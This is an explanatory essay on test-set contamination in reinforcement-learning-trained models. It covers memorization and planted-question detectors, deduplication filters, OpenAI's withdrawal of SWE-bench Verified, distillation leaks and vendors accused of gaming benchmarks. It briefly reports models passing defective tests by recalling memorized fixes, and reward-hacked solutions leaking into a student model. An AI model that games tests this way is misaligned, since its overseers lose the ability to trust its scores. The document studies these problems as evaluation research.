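The partial-prompt test checks for exact wording. Suppose a web page contained the question "Which exponents greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect power?" and listed all seven. A model trained on that page might know the answer to the MATH-500 question without being able to complete its text. Translations and close variants cause the same problem. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses overlap in meaning and cannot establish that a particular question was in the training data.

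Later training can also hide memorization. Wu and colleagues reported that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the questions, while the finished Qwen3-8B, after further training, completed only 5.8%. Testing only the finished model could easily make its pretraining data seem much cleaner than it was. The test is also poorly suited to detecting questions that leak in during reinforcement learning.

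The tests can give conflicting results for the same benchmark. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated because spurious training sharply raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it. Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 also cut accuracy on its supposedly leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the model completed only 0.4% of the MinervaMath questions. Neither study establishes whether the model knows the material in another form or the layers that Yan and colleagues identified do more than recall leaked answers.

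Memory tests can also give false positives. When Wu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B both completed 5% of the LiveMathBench questions, presumably because some endings are easy to guess. New benchmarks can show how often this happens, but only for models that finished pretraining before the questions appeared. AIME 2025 is therefore a useful control for Qwen2.5 but a doubtful one for a model trained in 2026.

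### Results that need retesting

Conclusions that depend on Qwen2.5 models and benchmarks from before 2025 are the most doubtful. Shao and colleagues tried two data-saving methods, TTRL and training on a single labelled problem, on ten models. Both methods consistently helped the Qwen models, but with few exceptions they did not help the Llama and OLMo models. Zuo and colleagues did improve Llama-3.1-8B with TTRL, so the method can work outside the Qwen family, but it needs tests on more model families and on new questions.

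Starting scores also need checking, because a low one exaggerates the gain from training. TTRL reports a gain of 37 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a starting score of 46.7%, but the untrained model scores 72.2% without its chat template, which would reduce the gain to 11 points. The starting score matters even more for the claim that RLVR tolerates grading errors. Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8%, so the 3.8 points it lost to inverted rewards were only about 5% of its improvement. But Wu and colleagues got 67.6% from the same untrained model by leaving out the template, and measured from that score, the lost points are nearly half of the improvement.

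Rahman and colleagues' result that eight tasks can teach a Qwen model about as much as thousands should be treated the same way. If a benchmark mostly measures what a model already remembers, the model will score well after any training that helps it recall the answers, and additional labels will appear useless. Comparing two methods on the same model is safer because contamination can raise both scores, but contamination can still hide the advantage of better labels.

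The evidence is stronger for Wang and colleagues' CARE, which buys answers to the most useful fifth of the tasks. It matched full labelling on Phi-4-mini, which is not a Qwen model, and nearly matched it on logic puzzles, where memorized competition answers do not help. Its results on the Qwen3 models still need to be confirmed on newer mathematics questions.

A convincing retest would use questions newer than the model, test models from several families, and measure gains from the model's score with its best prompt before RL training. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a control run with spurious rewards, because labels are worth buying only if they improve the model more than random rewards do. In the original experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on one labelled problem scored 4.6 points higher on MATH-500 than training with random rewards. The advantage was 5.7 points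 with labels from the model's own votes and 7.7 points with correct answers to every problem.

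## Planted test questions and a withdrawn benchmark

Only Alibaba knows which questions went into Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't check whether a memory test's result is correct. Researchers can instead contaminate a model themselves. They add some benchmark questions to a training set, hold back similar ones, and see whether a detector can tell the two groups apart.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen planted question higher than a randomly chosen held-back one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1.

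### The traces that training leaves

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained Qwen2-7B, an older Alibaba model, with GRPO on 640 prompts, including 64 planted questions from MATH-500, and held back another 64 MATH-500 questions. Both groups contained only questions that the model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts, since the others would have given GRPO no training signal. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on worked solutions and matched the runs so that each copy had trained on the planted questions about once by the first checkpoint and twice by the second.

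The study tested two detectors that rely on likelihood. One uses the loss, which is low when the model gives the reference solution a high probability. The other, Min-k%, uses only the least probable tokens in the solution, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model gives a very low probability.

| Training | AUC with loss | AUC with Min-k% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
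| Fine-tuning, first checkpoint | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning, second checkpoint | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, first checkpoint | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, second checkpoint | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Fine-tuning is detectable because it directly raises the probability of the solution text, which RLVR never shows the model. After RLVR, the loss on the planted solutions rose by 0.56 nats, which makes a typical token about 43% less probable, and the loss on the held-back solutions rose by almost the same amount. The difference between the groups stayed below 0.01 nats, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning, so the detectors had no usable signal.

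After RLVR, the model's accuracy on the planted questions rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on the held-back ones fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap between the groups grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, but more than half of that growth came from the decline on held-back questions. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so leaked questions could have inflated a benchmark score by a lot or by very little. Neither likelihood test would have detected the leak.

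The result comes from one small model trained for only two passes, and many RLVR runs repeat their tasks far more often. According to Dai and colleagues, Zhang et al. (2026) found that training questions became easier to detect as RLVR continued.

Reinforcement learning can leave a trace in the likelihoods a model assigns to text if the reward depends on the text itself. Yin et al. (2026), whose method Dai and colleagues also tested, use reinforcement learning to detect text a model has already seen. They train a suspect model further, rewarding it for reconstructing a piece of text, and expect it to do better on text it has seen before. The method separated planted questions from the others.

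### Detectors for reinforcement learning

Tao and colleagues looked for a trace in the model's behaviour instead. A policy that has earned rewards on a question tends to settle on one route to the answer. Their detector, Self-Critique, has the model answer a question, then shows it that answer and asks for a different solution. For every token in both responses, the detector records the entropy,

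$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ comes next. Entropy is near zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two lists of entropies, the score is

$$\cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)},$$

with zeros added to the shorter list before the cosine. For responses of 400 and 500 tokens and a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.72. A high score means that the model hesitated in much the same places both times, so it probably had trouble leaving its usual route.

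Tao and colleagues planted half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems in a set of about 46,000 mathematics tasks, along with computer-generated logic puzzles that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In detecting the planted questions, Self-Critique had an average AUC across the four kinds of question of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. On logic puzzles with a smaller Qwen model, its AUC was about 0.60 whether training used PPO, GRPO or DAPO.

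These results are too weak to show that any single question has leaked. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions have leaked and that the scores of leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.70, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the clean questions, or about 22, would catch about nine of the leaked ones. Comparing average scores over hundreds of questions would be more reliable, but requires a set of similar questions known to be clean. The AIME results are also uncertain. Each year's contest gave only 15 planted and 15 clean problems, so an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of roughly 0.18.

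Detection is even harder when a model has already seen the questions in pretraining. When Tao and colleagues planted half of the GSM8K test questions, Self-Critique worked much better on the questions that showed little sign of earlier exposure. It is therefore least dependable on old public benchmarks, where people have most reason to suspect a leak. Self-Critique also needs token probabilities, though those of the three most likely tokens at each step are enough. Outsiders could not apply it to the full reasoning of commercial models whose developers show only summaries.

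Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked inside the model. They write several questions similar to the one under suspicion, blank out the key information in each, and measure how far the model's internal representation moves. If blanking moves the suspect question by $S_0$, and the similar questions by $\mu$ on average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the first measure is

$$\frac{S_0 - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

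For example, if the average shift is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, a shift of 12 gives a value of 2. This measure is based on the idea that the representation of a memorized question depends unusually strongly on the question's exact details. A second measure compares the direction of the shift with the average direction for the similar questions, and a third records how much the representation varies when the blanked question is reworded. LaRA compares all three with values from clean questions and averages them over the layers.

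Gwak and colleagues tested released models with known RLVR data. For each model, they took 30 olympiad-level problems from its training set and 30 from AIME 2026. Their best initial result was an AUC of 0.80, plus or minus about 0.11, on LIMR. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean questions, LaRA flagged 46% of the trained ones. In the benchmark with 50 leaked questions out of 500, those rates would produce 23 correct flags and about 22 wrong ones.

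Gwak and colleagues took their two groups of questions from different sources, so LaRA may partly detect differences between AIME problems and other olympiad problems. Comparing each question with similar ones should reduce this effect but may not remove it. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing both groups from MATH-500. They also looked for traces of the planted questions inside Qwen2-7B, by measuring how well a simple classifier and the model's own output layer could read the reference solution from each layer. In the deeper layers, fine-tuning favoured the planted questions by 0.042 and 0.182 nats on these two measures, compared with only 0.002 and 0.028 for RLVR. LaRA measures something else and may still work, but it needs to be tested on planted and clean questions from the same source. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used on most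 commercial models.

### Removing test questions before training

Detecting contamination after training is unreliable, so builders try to remove test questions beforehand. The method that takes the least compute looks for strings of words shared with the test questions. DeepSeek's filter, for example, looks for ten consecutive matching tokens. This method catches copies but misses rewordings. The question "Which exponents greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect power?" would pass such a filter, even though counting the exponents in its answer gives the answer to the MATH-500 question about perfect $n$th powers.

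A second method compares the meanings of questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. When He and colleagues compared DeepMath-103K with other training sets, they counted two questions as the same if their similarity exceeded 0.98, and found that 82,810 of its problems were not in the other sets. A threshold this strict misses many rewordings, but a looser one would match different problems on the same topic.

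To remove benchmark questions, He and colleagues therefore added a language model's judgement. For each of the 2,869,000 raw questions, an embedding search found the five most similar questions in 14 benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B then judged whether any of the five was the same question or a paraphrase, and the researchers discarded the raw question if so. This required up to about 14 million comparisons.

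The raw collection drew only on the training portions of public datasets, yet the filter found matches for 90% of the questions in AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The share was 76.6% for MATH-500, 35.7% for MinervaMath and 33.6% for OlympiadBench. Scores on the first three benchmarks would have been unreliable for any model trained on the raw collection.

These rates probably overstate how many questions leaked, because the filter also caught problems that were related but different. In one match that He and colleagues print, a forum user asks how many routes lead across a 20-by-20 grid, while the AIME problem is to count the paths across an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times. In another, the raw question is to find the largest amount that nobody can pay exactly with coins worth 3, 5 and 9, while the AMC question uses coins worth 6, 10 and 15 and requires the sum of that amount's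 digits. The answers are 7 and 11, so memorizing the first would not help with the second, though learning the method might.

Losing some good practice problems is acceptable if it makes the benchmark cleaner. Letting a reworded test question through is a more serious error, and the examples don't show how often that happens. A dataset builder could measure this by rewording a few hundred benchmark questions, mixing them in with the raw problems, and counting how many pass the filter. Rewordings are probably common in commercial data. Huxiu reports that a model developer who buys 100,000 items may change their form to make 300,000. If some of the originals were test questions, a search for shared strings could miss their variants.

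### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had released in August 2024. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each task in the benchmark comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it can't see. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

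For the audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be seriously defective. Huxiu calls the audit a spot check, which wrongly suggests a random sample. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, the other 362 tasks in the benchmark are probably defective less often. If none of them were defective, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

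In 49 of the defective tasks, the tests required a detail that was missing from the description. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests covered features beyond those described. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

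These defects limited what the benchmark could measure. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 defective ones would score 83.6%, so any higher score would require passing tasks that a good programmer should fail. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

A model can pass such tasks if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 referred to this parameter and the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Defective tests gave contaminated models a larger advantage, because passing them took knowledge that a model could hardly get from the task.

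OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced a fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed its published examples by hand. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so the evidence shows that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how much this raised any model's score.

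OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Under the same questioning, models had shown less contamination on it, and none could recite a complete fix. OpenAI dropped that recommendation after a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so thin that incomplete fixes passed.

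The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. SWE-bench Verified remains in use elsewhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carries the label "Flawed", but the group uses 484 of the 500 tasks in its own tests.

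### Contamination through a teacher

A model that has memorized these fixes could pass them on through distillation. Suppose a developer removes every SWE-bench question from its prompts, then trains a student model on a commercial teacher model's solutions to other tasks from the same software projects. If the teacher includes a memorized fix in one of its solutions, the student learns it too. The risk is greater when the teacher also writes the questions, because it may reproduce a benchmark question it has memorized. The developer also has to compare the teacher's full output with the benchmark's reference solutions, because comparing prompts with benchmark questions can't catch a leak in the solutions.

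The evidence for this route is indirect. OpenAI showed that leading models can recite test material when questioned persistently, but not that they do so while solving ordinary tasks. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a few undesirable solutions can slip through a filter and affect a student, but those solutions were reward hacks rather than recited test material. A direct test would be to plant questions in the teacher's training data alone, train a student on the teacher's solutions to other problems, and compare the student's scores on planted and held-back questions.

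Buyers of distilled data may not know which models generated it. Huxiu reports that some Chinese data companies use many accounts and automated scripts to collect reasoning from leading commercial and open models. The companies tidy the text, check a little of it by hand, and sell it as advanced reasoning data. Buyers who don't know the source models can't investigate what those models had memorized.

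### Companies that sell both tests and training data

The same article, from 22 November 2026, describes a more deliberate form of contamination. According to Huxiu, some companies publish a benchmark that nearly all models fail, then sell developers matching training data. Huxiu also accuses them of rewording test questions to help customers raise their scores, and of making benchmarks harder with vague instructions or graders that reject valid solutions. It quotes a blog by the researcher Jinyan Su, who remarks that low scores bring in customers for the data.

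An earlier Huxiu article, from 3 November, mentions developers buying questions to climb the rankings, but presents this as unconfirmed industry talk. The later article takes some of its reporting from the same outlet, Silicon Star, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one. Both rely heavily on unnamed insiders.

Other sources support the motive but do not confirm the alleged sales. In an interview that TMTPost published in October 2026, Yunzhong He, who leads post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, said that the data that improves a model is closely related to the way a benchmark grades it. A company that mass-produces data resembling a benchmark risks what he called "bench-maxxing". Scale AI itself sells training data and helped create the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. In the talk *State of Data* (2026), Sean Cai also discussed benchmark suppliers that sell training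 data, and argued that gaming benchmarks hides what models can really do.

Training a model for a benchmark does not always involve contamination. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher who took part in the same interview, argued that trying to raise a benchmark score is useful if the benchmark's tasks are worth doing. A package of new accounting tasks could make a model better at accounting and also raise its score on an accounting benchmark, while a package of reworded test questions might only raise the score. A buyer could tell which kind of package it had by testing the trained model on accounting tasks from an unrelated supplier.

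### New, private and generated questions

New questions are the simplest remedy, but they don't stay new, and even questions in a new contest may rely on old ideas, as the coin problem shows. Benchmarks can also become too easy before they leak. TMTPost's *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026) cites the tracking site BenchLM, which found that the best model scored above 90 on 105 of 295 benchmarks. It also describes three new workplace tests from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells training data.

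Private tests last longer than public ones, and OpenAI recommends them. It cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. At the usual prices for RLVR tasks, 500 private tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, before any human grading. Secrecy also makes defects harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it could read the public tasks and run their tests, but outsiders would have to trust the owner of a private benchmark or persuade the owner to allow an audit. A developer also receives the prompts as soon as the test begins, unless it lets the owner run the model on separate computers.

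Program-generated questions, such as the logic puzzles that Tao and colleagues used, rule out memorized answers. But they cover a narrow range of skills, and a developer can train on the same type of puzzle without seeing any of the test questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on small logic puzzles, which greatly raised its score on larger ones. The model really learned to solve the puzzles, but a buyer who took the score as a measure of general reasoning would be misled.

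A program can also change the numbers in an existing benchmark question. A model that recites the stored answer will fail, but one that has memorized the method may still succeed. Qwen kept its accuracy on such variants despite having memorized many benchmark questions, so a steady score doesn't prove that the original questions never leaked.
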